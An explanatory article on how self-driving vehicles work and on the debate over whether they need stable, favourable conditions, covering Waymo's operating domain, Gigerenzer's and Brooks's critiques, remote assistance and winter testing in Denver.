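# Self-driving vehicles in changing conditions, and the argument that they need favourable ones

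## How a self-driving vehicle works and how its operating limits are defined

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all of the driving for at least part of a journey, while nobody on board has to watch the road. In 1989, a small neural network called ALVINN was already steering a test vehicle. Companies in the United States, China and the Gulf now sell rides in robotaxis, which have no human driver on board. People disagree about how far the technology can spread. Some critics hold that such vehicles will work only where somebody keeps conditions favourable. Many developers expect the limits to ease as sensors improve and more data is collected, and others regard a vehicle with stated limits as a well-engineered one. Much of the dispute depends on how the software handles scenes unlike those it was built for, and on which conditions the operators claim to cover.

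### One moment of driving

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h along a city street at dusk. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb 30 metres ahead, and a pedestrian on the pavement just short of the van is walking towards the road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which separate modules process such a scene in a fixed order. The sequence repeats many times a second.

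A self-driving vehicle first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, so they can read traffic lights and signs. Lidar bounces laser light off surrounding objects to measure their shape in three dimensions. Radar measures how fast things move, and it still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary and the largest American robotaxi operator, treats the combination as indispensable in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla disagrees and relies on cameras alone. The vehicle must also work out its own position, which many designs do by matching sensor readings against a detailed stored map.

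Perception software turns these measurements into a description of the street that might include a stationary van, a pedestrian moving at walking pace and the edges of the drivable surface. Prediction software then forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. The pedestrian may stop at the kerb or step out. Planning software chooses a path and a speed that allow for both possibilities, perhaps by slowing and moving a little to the left. Control software converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

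A modular system is easy to inspect because an engineer can look at each module's output and find the one that failed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes two weaknesses. First, errors carry through to later modules, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Second, each module passes on only the information its designers thought important. If the perception software reports only a box labelled "pedestrian", the planner cannot use the fact that the pedestrian is looking at her phone.

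### Learned systems and hand-written rules

Some of these steps run on hand-written rules, in which a programmer has specified the responses in advance. Others run on learned systems, which engineers train on examples or in simulation. Perception is nearly always learned, because nobody has found a workable set of rules for picking a pedestrian out of millions of pixels. Prediction is usually learned too, while control mostly uses conventional formulas. Designers differ most over whether planning should use rules or learning.

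*PDM-Closed* is a hand-written planner that won a 2023 research competition called the nuPlan Challenge. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes how it works. The planner assumes that everyone nearby will keep moving at their current velocity for the next four seconds. It generates 15 candidate trajectories with different target speeds, scores each for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the best score. In the street scene, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 5.6 metres in those four seconds, which may put her in the lane. Trajectories that would take the car to the same spot at the same time score badly, so a slower one is chosen. Anyone can check afterwards why the car braked. But the planner cannot change lanes, so if the van had stopped in the lane instead of at the kerb, the car would have waited behind it.

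Engineers usually train a learned planner in two stages. First it imitates recorded human driving, which makes it competent in common situations but leaves gaps where the recordings contain few examples. Then it practises, largely in simulation, and is rewarded for keeping safe margins and penalised for collisions. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) describe the usual trade-off: rule-based planners are predictable and explainable but often cope badly with the complexity of real traffic, while learned planners adapt better but are harder to interpret and sometimes commit safety violations.

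The more radical step is to train the whole chain as one network. In this "end-to-end" training, the software compares the final driving output with an example of good driving and sends the error back through every layer, including those that process raw sensor data. Perception then keeps whatever information helps the driving, including details that no programmer would have listed. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez.

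End-to-end systems can have distinct internal parts. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current designs keep explicit representations of objects, maps and free space, and train them jointly around the final plan. Waymo's vehicles are an example. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that combines images with general knowledge and can flag oddities such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and proposes trajectories. During training, error signals run back through all three components. A separate layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

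Waymo presents that last layer as the decisive advantage over a pure end-to-end system. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He is arguing against a rival product, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* judges the differences smaller than either company admits. The popular view that Waymo's system consists of hand-written rules seems out of date. Waymo still uses fixed constraints, but mainly to check proposals from learned models, and it describes even the checking software as partly learned.

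### When the road differs from the training data

A learned system is only as good as the match between its training and its use. Let *x* stand for the inputs, such as camera images, and *y* for the correct response to them. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of meeting a given input, and *p*(*y*|*x*) the probability that a given response is the correct one for that input. Distribution shift in its simplest form, also called covariate shift, is then

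*p*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*x*) ≠ *p*ᵤₛₑ(*x*), while *p*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*y*|*x*) = *p*ᵤₛₑ(*y*|*x*).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The images look different at night, but the car should still yield to a pedestrian. Training ties the model's output to the correct answer only for inputs similar to the training examples. For other inputs, the output may be right or badly wrong.

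The correct response can also change while the inputs stay much the same, which means that *p*(*y*|*x*) changes but *p*(*x*) does not. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift, and they mention that changes in tyre friction alter how the environment itself behaves. In the pedestrian example, ignoring reaction time, the car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *v* is its speed, *μ* the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 km/h and an illustrative *μ* of 0.7, for dry asphalt, this is about 9 metres. At 0.2, for an icy surface, it is about 31 metres, slightly more than the distance to the van. Thin ice can look like damp tarmac, so the camera image may hardly differ. Yet the car can wait to see what the pedestrian does on the dry road, while on the icy one it should already have slowed down.

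The remedies also differ. More night-time images will help with darkness, but more images of damp-looking roads will not help with ice unless the vehicle can also measure grip, because *x* lacks the information needed to tell ice from a damp road.

Hand-written rules have no training data, so they aren't subject to distribution shift in the strict sense, but they can still fail when their programmers' assumptions are wrong. For example, a planner programmed to predict that pedestrians will keep a constant velocity will be wrong about one who starts running, in daylight or at night.

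### The levels and the operational design domain

Developers cannot train or program a system for everything, so the industry has terms for stating where a system is supposed to work. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level applies to the feature in use, so one car may operate at different levels on the same trip. At Level 2, a form of what people commonly call driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human in the driver's seat stays responsible. At Level 3, the system drives but may prompt the human to take over.

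A Level 4 vehicle drives without a human backup inside a limited domain. If it cannot continue, it has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces older SAE wording that requires a Level 5 car to drive in all conditions that a human driver can manage, so the car could still stop for a blizzard that would stop a person.

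A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. It can be very narrow. The example under *operational design domain* in an international vocabulary of transport terms is a system for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no road works.

A system's operating domain differs from its training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. The detector is not expected to recognise a Chinese sign, which is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may include too few examples for the detector to learn it. A vehicle can therefore encounter unfamiliar inputs while staying within the conditions its operator has declared.

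### Waymo's domain in California

On 28 January 2026, Waymo sent *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service in the state. The attached *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* describes a domain far broader than the freeway example. It covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours of the day and night. It also covers all rain and fog, though the vehicles tend to slow down as conditions worsen. The only weather exclusion is for driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway, so falling snow alone does not rule it out. Waymo is preparing for winter service in colder cities such as Denver.

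The domain also has a geographic boundary, which makes this a Level 4 service however broad the other entries are. The document restates the text that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025, which differs only in geography from an application the department approved in March 2025.

The operating domain in Waymo's filing sets the outer limit of the service, but Waymo may offer less on a given day because it reserves the right to restrict operations at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. The filing is evidence of what Waymo designed the vehicles to do and what a regulator accepted, but not of how well they do it. For example, the DMV has barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways since 11 November 2026, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

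### Three meanings of "favourable conditions"

The filing shows why the claim that self-driving vehicles need favourable conditions is too vague to test as it stands. People who make it may mean clear weather and good light, which matter mostly to sensing and perception. Waymo's declared requirements in this area are modest, ruling out only roads covered by snow or ice.

People who say self-driving vehicles need favourable conditions may mean orderly roads and predictable people rather than good weather. Road works, a crowd leaving a stadium or a police officer waving traffic through a red light make prediction and planning harder, even in clear daylight. Waymo's statement doesn't list any of these, but a vehicle allowed on all city streets at all hours will encounter them, so they fall inside its operating domain by default.

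Favourable conditions may also mean support from maps and human helpers. Waymo surveys an area in detail before it opens a service there, and describes the map as an extra input that is especially useful in poor visibility. Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) explains that staff at a remote centre can give directions to a robotaxi that gets stuck. This remote assistance does not extend to continuous steering. A good map partly compensates for fog, and a remote helper partly compensates for a confusing junction. Driving through heavy rain therefore shows that a fleet can operate without clear weather, but not whether it could operate without its maps.

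### Who runs robotaxis, and where

In September 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis, roughly 80 per cent of them in California and Texas, and gave some 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Robotaxis : Waymo grossit à toute allure, mais l'Europe doit encore patienter* (Lautier). Counts of its service areas vary with how the boundaries are drawn. In November 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gave 15 metropolitan areas. Tesla started in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat, and was expanding to other parts of Texas by July 2026. Amazon's Zoox was offering free rides to selected users in San Francisco and Las Vegas by late 2025, and *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4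 new US cities* (Hindustan Times) reported in July 2026 that Zoox planned to add Austin and Miami.

In China the main operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, in cities that include Wuhan, Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 vehicles in early 2026, according to Mynet. WeRide also runs driverless rides with Uber in Abu Dhabi, and Dubai opened a commercial service on 30 March 2026. In Europe, which is further behind, Pony.ai and its partner Verne began driverless test rides with passengers in Zagreb in September 2026, as Dnews reports in *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. According to cash.ch's *Tesla, Waymo und Baidu*, the research firm BloombergNEF expected robotaxis worldwide to increase from about 8,000 in 2025 to 18,000 in 2026, and to make up only 1 per cent of the world's passenger cars by 2036.

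## The case that self-driving vehicles need a stable and favourable world

The few thousand robotaxis in selected cities could reflect a young technology that is still spreading or one that works only in suitable places. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people decide with little time and information, takes the second view, which he derives from a general claim about where algorithms succeed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran a research group at MIT, holds a milder version, based on eight years of scoring his own forecasts and on watching the cars near his house in San Francisco.

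### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer (2023) writes in *Psychological AI* that complex algorithms do best when the problem is well defined and stable and there is plenty of data. He adds that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce.

Gigerenzer takes the distinction between small and large worlds from decision theory. Let *S* be the set of all future states that could matter to a decision, and *C* the set of all their consequences. If the decision-maker knows both sets completely, the pair (*S*, *C*) is a "small world". A lottery is one, since the possible draws and the prizes are known in advance. In a "large world", nobody can list *S* and *C* in full, because the situation changes in unexpected ways. Gigerenzer holds that probabilities then lose their meaning, because they have to add up to 1 and nobody can divide that total among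 possibilities missing from the list. There is then no best choice to calculate, so the decision-maker needs a method that still works tolerably when the unexpected happens.

Chess and Go are his standard examples of stable situations, because the rules will be the same next year and the whole position is visible on the board. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he says that algorithms will beat people at such tasks but are "not good" where human behaviour is involved or where somebody has to predict the future. Driving on a busy street involves both. A chess program also trains on the same game it will later play, while the streets a driving system encounters may differ from those it trained on last year.

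A model's dependence on stable conditions affects how it should be tested. Researchers usually hold back a random part of their data and check the model on that. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and a co-author, 2022) calls for harder "out-of-population" tests, in which a model has to predict the future or outcomes in a region it was not trained on. A driving system trained on recordings from Phoenix, for example, would face a harder test in its first Denver winter than on held-back Phoenix recordings.

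### The Google Flu example

The example Gigerenzer returns to most often is Google's attempt to estimate how many doctor visits were due to flu, on the theory that people with symptoms search for them. As Gigerenzer tells it, Google's engineers examined 50 million search terms, tested 450 million algorithms and chose one that combined 45 terms. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on the following year. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the algorithm underestimated doctor visits for months because it had learned that flu is high in winter and low in summer. The engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the service down in 2015, after two more updates.

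Gigerenzer and his colleagues tried a rule with nothing to fit. Let *o*ₜ be the share of doctor visits that were for flu in week *t*, and *p*ₜ the prediction for that week. Their "recency heuristic" is

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁,

or in words, this week will be like last week. From March 2007 to August 2015 its average error was 9 per cent of the true value, compared with 20 per cent for Google's algorithm. It did better in every year.

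Throwing data away can sometimes help, as a story about a crocodile shows. A parent must decide whether a child should swim in the river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, so the long-run record favours the river. But yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child there. One more accident hardly changes the average, yet any sensible parent now chooses the trees, because the river has probably changed.

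### Gigerenzer's forecast for cars

Gigerenzer applies the principle to driving in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*. He says of Level 5 cars, which could drive wherever and whenever a human could, "I predict that we will not have self-driving cars of this kind." His reasons are that human drivers are unpredictable and that AI copes badly with uncertainty.

He expects Level 4 instead, where cars drive themselves in restricted areas. He says this "requires a stable environment and humans that are more predictable", and may eventually mean that people are no longer allowed to drive. In Kanebridge News' *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he makes the broader point that to get the most out of AI, "we have to make the world more predictable". The show notes to a later conversation, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*,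 include the same prediction of Level 4 with changed infrastructure and redesigned cities.

### Brooks's forecasts and reviews

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated forecasts and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. He reviewed them again in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), and in August 2026 he closed many of the remaining ones in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

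| Forecast of 2018 | Date given | Brooks's later comment |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Cruise's San Francisco service of 2023 does not count, because humans intervened |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Safe, since Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027 |
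| Driverless taxis in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Waymo has a service that looks like this, with humans in the loop |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city has given it any thought, except perhaps Singapore |

His caution has held up well against the industry's promises. He kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, mostly by executives and mostly from 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none had.

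Brooks's forecast for 2032, in the third row, is harder to defend. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service arrived eight years before that date, but he says it is not what everyone was expecting, because remote staff help the cars. For the 50-city forecast, he drops this objection and agrees to count services with remote helpers. This does little to weaken that forecast, since Waymo was still far short of 50 cities in late 2026. If such services also count for the 2032 forecast, it was plainly too pessimistic.

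Brooks thinks Waymo "looks to have a shot at succeeding", unlike Gigerenzer, who predicts that the technology will hit a permanent barrier. His doubt is about how much human labour the service needs. In the August review he counts "three separate crews of humans" behind Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff can send a car commands, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers, hired through an app called Honk, go out to shut doors that passengers leave open.

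### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Complex algorithms fitted to past data are reliable only where the situation is well defined and the future resembles the past.
2. Public roads do not meet this condition, because people behave unpredictably and events happen that nobody listed in advance.
3. Self-driving vehicles depend on such algorithms.
4. More data and computing power will not solve the problem, because it comes from the instability of the world.
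5. Self-driving vehicles will therefore drive reliably only where somebody keeps conditions favourable.

The first premise is stronger than Gigerenzer's published principle. He wrote that complex algorithms work *best* in stable situations, which allows that they may work well enough in others. The conclusion about cars doesn't follow unless "best" is replaced with "only".

People who hold the conclusion also mean different things by it. The weakest version is that vehicles depend on favourable conditions today, which is roughly Brooks's position. A stronger version is that they always will, as in Gigerenzer's forecast about Level 5.

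The strongest version of the argument is that roads and people should therefore change. Iapaolo (2023) comes close to it in *The system of autono-mobility*, where he argues that cities will have to change physically and socially before self-driving cars can spread through them. But he describes this as a precondition, not something to welcome. He recalls that when the motor car arrived, American cities cleared children and pedestrians off streets they had shared, and he calls it "at best, paradoxical" to simplify the world to make machines more autonomous. The recommendation itself comes largely from enthusiasts, such as the consultants and business writers Iapaolo cites, who regard the cars as nearly ready and want cities to prepare for them. Gigerenzer argues only that people must become more predictable *if* they want to benefit from a technology with limited abilities.

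### Harder than what?

The argument is often shortened to the claim that changing conditions are harder for learned systems than for fixed algorithms. This claim can mean two things, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The claim that self-driving vehicles need a stable world can mean that driving is harder than tasks with fixed rules, such as chess. That is surely true, and Iapaolo adds a useful comparison. Driverless shuttles already run between airport terminals, and driverless vehicles move goods around ports and mines. Their technology is much less advanced than a robotaxi's, but it works because the route is set and very little unexpected can happen on it. However, this compares two environments, and an airport loop would also be easier than a city street for hand-written software.

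The shorthand can also mean that a learned driver copes worse with change than a hand-written one would on the same road. The flu example seems to support this reading, as do lecture slides in which Gigerenzer pairs complex models with stable situations and simple ones with "uncertain, dynamic situations". But hand-written programs can be complex too. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was hand-written and relied on chess experts' knowledge and enormous calculation. Gigerenzer's principle would count against a million lines of hand-written driving code as much as against a neural network.

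Self-driving research does have a close relative of the flu rule. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a version that extends the latest trend:

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁ + (*o*ₜ₋₁ − *o*ₜ₋₂).

If *o* is a pedestrian's position instead of a flu rate, this assumes that she keeps walking at the same velocity. A pedestrian who was 2.8 metres from the kerb a second ago and is 1.4 metres from it now will reach it in one more second. The hand-written planner PDM-Closed forecasts traffic this way. So simple rules have a place in planning, though only direct experiments can show which kind of planner copes better with unfamiliar situations. Perception is nearly always learned, so the same comparison isn't possible there. Gigerenzer has a different objection to learned perception. He told Fractal that a child recognises school buses after seeing one or a few, while a neural network needs thousands of pictures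 and may still mistake a pattern of yellow stripes for a bus. He proposes building human-like intuitions about physics and psychology into AI, but this is a research programme rather than an existing fixed algorithm.

### How far the flu lesson carries

Later work on flu supports Gigerenzer's criticism of Google but not the broad lesson he draws. Yang, Ning and Kou (2021), in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics*, built a statistical model that combines Google searches with official flu reports and figures from other states. They trained it on a rolling window of the latest two years of data and compared it with the rule "same as last week" in 51 American areas from October 2014 to March 2020. The model's mean squared error was 28 per cent lower than the rule's (0.340 against 0.473), and the model beat the rule in every area. It was also more accurate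 in the 2019–20 season, when COVID-19 arrived (0.835 against 1.150). Google Flu Trends did far worse than the rule in the one season for which they could test it (2.186 against 0.665).

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a national forerunner of the model, tested on March 2009 to July 2015, a period that included the swine flu pandemic. The researchers compared its estimates with those of other methods, including one that simply reused the previous week's value. Google's search figures vary depending on the day they are downloaded, so the researchers repeated the test with data downloaded on 25 different days. On average, their model still beat the other methods.

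Last week's value is still hard to beat as a prediction. Yang and colleagues say that few existing models beat it at state level. Gigerenzer reports a study in which a neural network predicted best three to four weeks ahead, but nothing beat the simple rule at one to two weeks. He and his co-authors accept that complex and simple models each do better in some situations. Google's model probably failed because it relied on search terms alone, without the latest doctors' reports, and because the engineers revised it only occasionally. Using large amounts of data was not in itself the problem.

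A robotaxi partly resembles both flu models. It scans the street many times a second, so a pedestrian's change of direction shows up in its data almost at once. But its learned responses to that data don't change until its developer sends an update. The flu evidence therefore gives some reason to worry about new kinds of scene, but much less reason to worry about ordinary movement.

Gigerenzer's other evidence about human behaviour covers much longer periods than a driver has to consider. He cites predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend and of how fragile families will fare, where he finds that simple methods typically do as well as complex ones. A car has to predict where a cyclist will be in the next few seconds, which depends a good deal on momentum. It can also slow down when its prediction is uncertain, an option that a forecaster of flu or crime doesn't have. Driving safely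 therefore takes less foresight than the argument assumes, at least where slowing down is itself safe.

### Are roads too unstable?

Nobody disputes that unexpected things happen on streets. Iapaolo mentions hand signals from construction workers, pedestrians who break the rules, and "unwritten conventions". In November 2025, a FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet on the steep street outside Brooks's house when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past the truck, under or beside the overhanging load. Brooks walked at the car until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning round, and he infers that a remote worker had told it to. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round at once. This is one incident, told by a critic, and nobody knows what the car would have done if he had not stepped in. But it illustrates the second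 premise, because the difficulty, as Brooks tells it, was in understanding what people were doing.

Some driving conditions are stable. Gravity and braking distances don't change, and traffic law changes slowly. A 1968 international convention sets the shapes and colours of road signs in many countries. Even when a learned system meets something new, it may not stay new to the system for long. Iapaolo recounts that when people began wearing masks in 2020, face recognition software trained on bare faces began to fail. Developers then made new training data, in some cases by drawing masks onto old photographs. He takes the episode as a warning, because a car that fails when it meets something new at speed can do more harm than a phone that won't unlock. But the episode also shows that developers could repair a system after a change in the world made it fail.

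Deployment so far counts most clearly against the idea that people must first become more predictable. Waymo already sells rides on streets full of human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Brooks had expected some city to ban human drivers from a large area, so that driverless cars could coordinate with one another without "some bad human driver" interfering. In August 2026 he conceded that he had been too optimistic and that the latest date he had given for the first such ban was "in grave danger". Driverless taxis began operating without one. Iapaolo's claim, first submitted in 2021, that cities must change *before* such cars can spread now looks too strong. The cars still don't handle everything they meet, though, as their trouble with floods and road works shows.

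Weather is a similar case. Brooks recalls that Cruise, in its early days, stopped its San Francisco service at any hint of fog. Waymo's approved domain in California now includes all fog. A limit that one company treated as necessary was not permanent, which is evidence against the "always" version of the conclusion. Snow-covered roads remain outside Waymo's approved domain, and Brooks noted in January that the company had made no promises about cities where snow often piles up.

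### Does human help count as a favourable condition?

For this argument, remote help counts as a favourable condition when it replaces the car's own judgement about the road. A company could reply that remote staff, unlike good weather and empty streets, are part of the service, so relying on them is no different from relying on brakes. But a car that needs to be told it may pass a dead traffic light works only where somebody is available to tell it. Shutting a door for the car does not replace its judgement, although a taxi driver would not need a second crew to do it.

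Brooks goes further and says that cars with this kind of help are "somewhat less" than Level 4. The standard definition is less strict than he implies. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state by itself, but it may still request advice after pulling over. If the connection fails and the car stops out of harm's way, it was safe without the helpers, although it still needed them to be useful.

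A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this distinction. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. According to the company's account, which Brooks reproduces, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a spike in requests created a backlog. Waiting cars blocked junctions, so stopping was not harmless, and Waymo suspended the service. Brooks suggests that the cars needed a human at every dark signal, whereas Waymo says they "may occasionally" ask, which implies far less dependence. On either account, demand for help rose across the whole city at once. Brooks worries about an earthquake, which could cut the mobile network and leave the helpers looking after themselves.

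Waymo responded by giving the cars information about the outage so that they could proceed with fewer checks with staff. Brooks regards this as removing a safety feature because the company had too few staff to support it. It might equally be the normal way for cars to become less dependent on staff, with cautious checks at first and fewer as experience grows. Only the cars' later record at traffic lights without power can show which interpretation is right.

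For contrast, Brooks points to his own company, Robust AI, whose warehouse robots have no remote operators and "just work". But he adds that anybody in the warehouse can take hold of a robot and redirect it. So these robots also have human helpers, and they work in an orderly building.

### What would refute it

The most useful number for testing the claim about today's cars is the rate of human intervention, which the companies do not publish. Brooks calls it the "key metric" because it will decide whether the business is profitable, and he repeats a belief, without giving a source, that cars need help every few miles. If an operator published the rate and it fell close to zero while the service spread to more cities, worse weather and busier streets, that would show that the cars no longer depended on human helpers, even if they still needed detailed maps.

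A single car that could drive wherever and whenever a competent human can would disprove Gigerenzer's Level 5 forecast. The lack of such a car so far is only weak evidence for his forecast, because people who expect the limits to shrink also agree that nobody has built one. His forecast has no end date, so the passage of time alone cannot prove it.

The stable-world principle is harder to test because "stable" is easy to redefine. If robotaxis fail in a city, one can say the city was too unstable, and if they succeed, that it was stable after all. To avoid this, researchers would have to rank streets in advance by the amount of road work, crowding and rule-breaking, then compare robotaxi and human crashes per mile on the same streets. People also crash more on chaotic streets, so a higher robotaxi crash rate there would be weak evidence for the principle. Gigerenzer's view implies that the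 robotaxi crash rate should rise relative to the human rate as streets become less predictable. If the relative rate stayed the same or fell, the principle would be a poor guide to driving, even if it fits chess and flu.

Whether cities should rebuild their streets or restrict human drivers depends on what residents would give up as well as on crash statistics. But the argument for these changes relies heavily on the claim that self-driving cars cannot manage without them. If the cars can, advocates have to justify dedicated lanes and bans on human drivers by their added benefits, such as faster traffic or fewer deaths.

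## The case that the limits recede with better sensors, data and simulation

Developers of self-driving vehicles see a restriction on where or when a car drives as a sign of what its maker has tested so far, and they expect more testing to lift it. Weather gives them their best reply to Gigerenzer's claim that more data cannot overcome an unstable world. Snow returns every winter and follows the same physics each time, so a company can measure how it blocks sensors and reduces grip, and then design for both. The ways snow can lie on a street are easier to study than everything people might do there, which nobody can list.

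Waymo's winter programme is the main test of this reply, because the company's approved operating domain in California excludes only one weather condition, roads covered in snow or ice.

### Waymo's method for winter

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, published in October 2025, sets out four steps, the first of which is to work out what winter driving consists of. The company separates snowfall (from a light dusting to a whiteout), road surface conditions and roadside snowbanks. Falling snow hides things from sensors, ice lengthens braking distances and snowbanks narrow the lanes, so each calls for a different response. By the time of publication, Waymo's vehicles had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

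The next step is to design a single system for all cities instead of a special winter version. Heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Each car also shares what it finds with the rest of the fleet in that city, which partly solves the problem of thin ice that looks like damp tarmac. If a car slips slightly on a bridge, it detects ice that didn't show in any image, and the next car can approach more slowly, but the first car still has to drive on the ice to find it.

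Waymo then tests the system on public roads, in simulation, and on closed tracks where it makes the cars lose traction on ice. One simulated scene puts a car on Bourbon Street in New Orleans during a once-in-a-century snowfall. The last step is to open service gradually, with guidelines on when the cars will operate in local conditions, which allow for days when they stay parked.

All of this is the company's own account. The snow mileage is also small by Waymo's standards. In the same post, Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles, so anything under 100,000 miles in snow is equal to less than 0.1 per cent of that total. Waymo does not state how many of the snow miles had a human at the wheel. The snow mileage may be enough to learn what snow looks like, but it is far too little to establish how often the cars would have a serious crash in it.

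### Sensors built for snow

Waymo planned its current hardware with winter in mind, and road trips to colder places shaped the design, according to *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (Waymo, 2024). Each sensor has a way to keep its view clear and more range than it normally needs, so it can still detect objects far enough away when bad weather reduces that range.

Waymo began driverless operations with its sixth-generation system in February 2026, and describes the changes in *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (2026). The new 17-megapixel cameras have higher resolution, so the vehicle needs fewer than half as many as before. Engineers altered the lidar to see better through freeway spray and wrote new radar algorithms for rain and snow. In The Colorado Sun's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026), Waymo's Chris Bonelli says that the Ojai,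 the electric van that carries the system, "was designed for snow" and that onboard heaters stop ice from building up on the sensors.

Reporters have ridden in the Ojai, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of its heaters or radar in a snowstorm. A clean lens solves only part of the problem, because falling snow still comes between the car and the objects it has to detect.

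Carrying its first customers did not test the van on snowy streets either. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Waymo opened it to everyone in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. Snow on the streets is very rare in all three. Waymo had about 300 of the vans in commercial service by then, according to *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (AutoTechInsight, 2026).

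### What Denver shows so far

Waymo's next step was Denver, where *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (Blyn, 2026) dates the first public rides to 1 September 2026. The city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, or 47 by the long-term figure for its airport, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets under five. Those figures come from TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, which adds that Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) does not mention snow.

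Denver officials told a council committee in November that Waymo had 60 vehicles covering 50 square miles, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. But no official has vouched for the cars' winter driving. Under Colorado law, Waymo certified its own technology as safe by ticking a box on a form. In the European Union, the authorities' approval of a system covers the weather in which it may drive, so Waymo's plan to serve Munich from late 2027 may bring the outside check that Denver lacks.

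Waymo began testing in Denver in September 2025, but the winter that followed was warm and dry, so it had less practice in snow there than it may have hoped for. In Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026), the company says that data from snowier cities will prepare the whole fleet. This is reasonable if snow in Michigan is enough like snow in Colorado for the system to generalise from one to the other.

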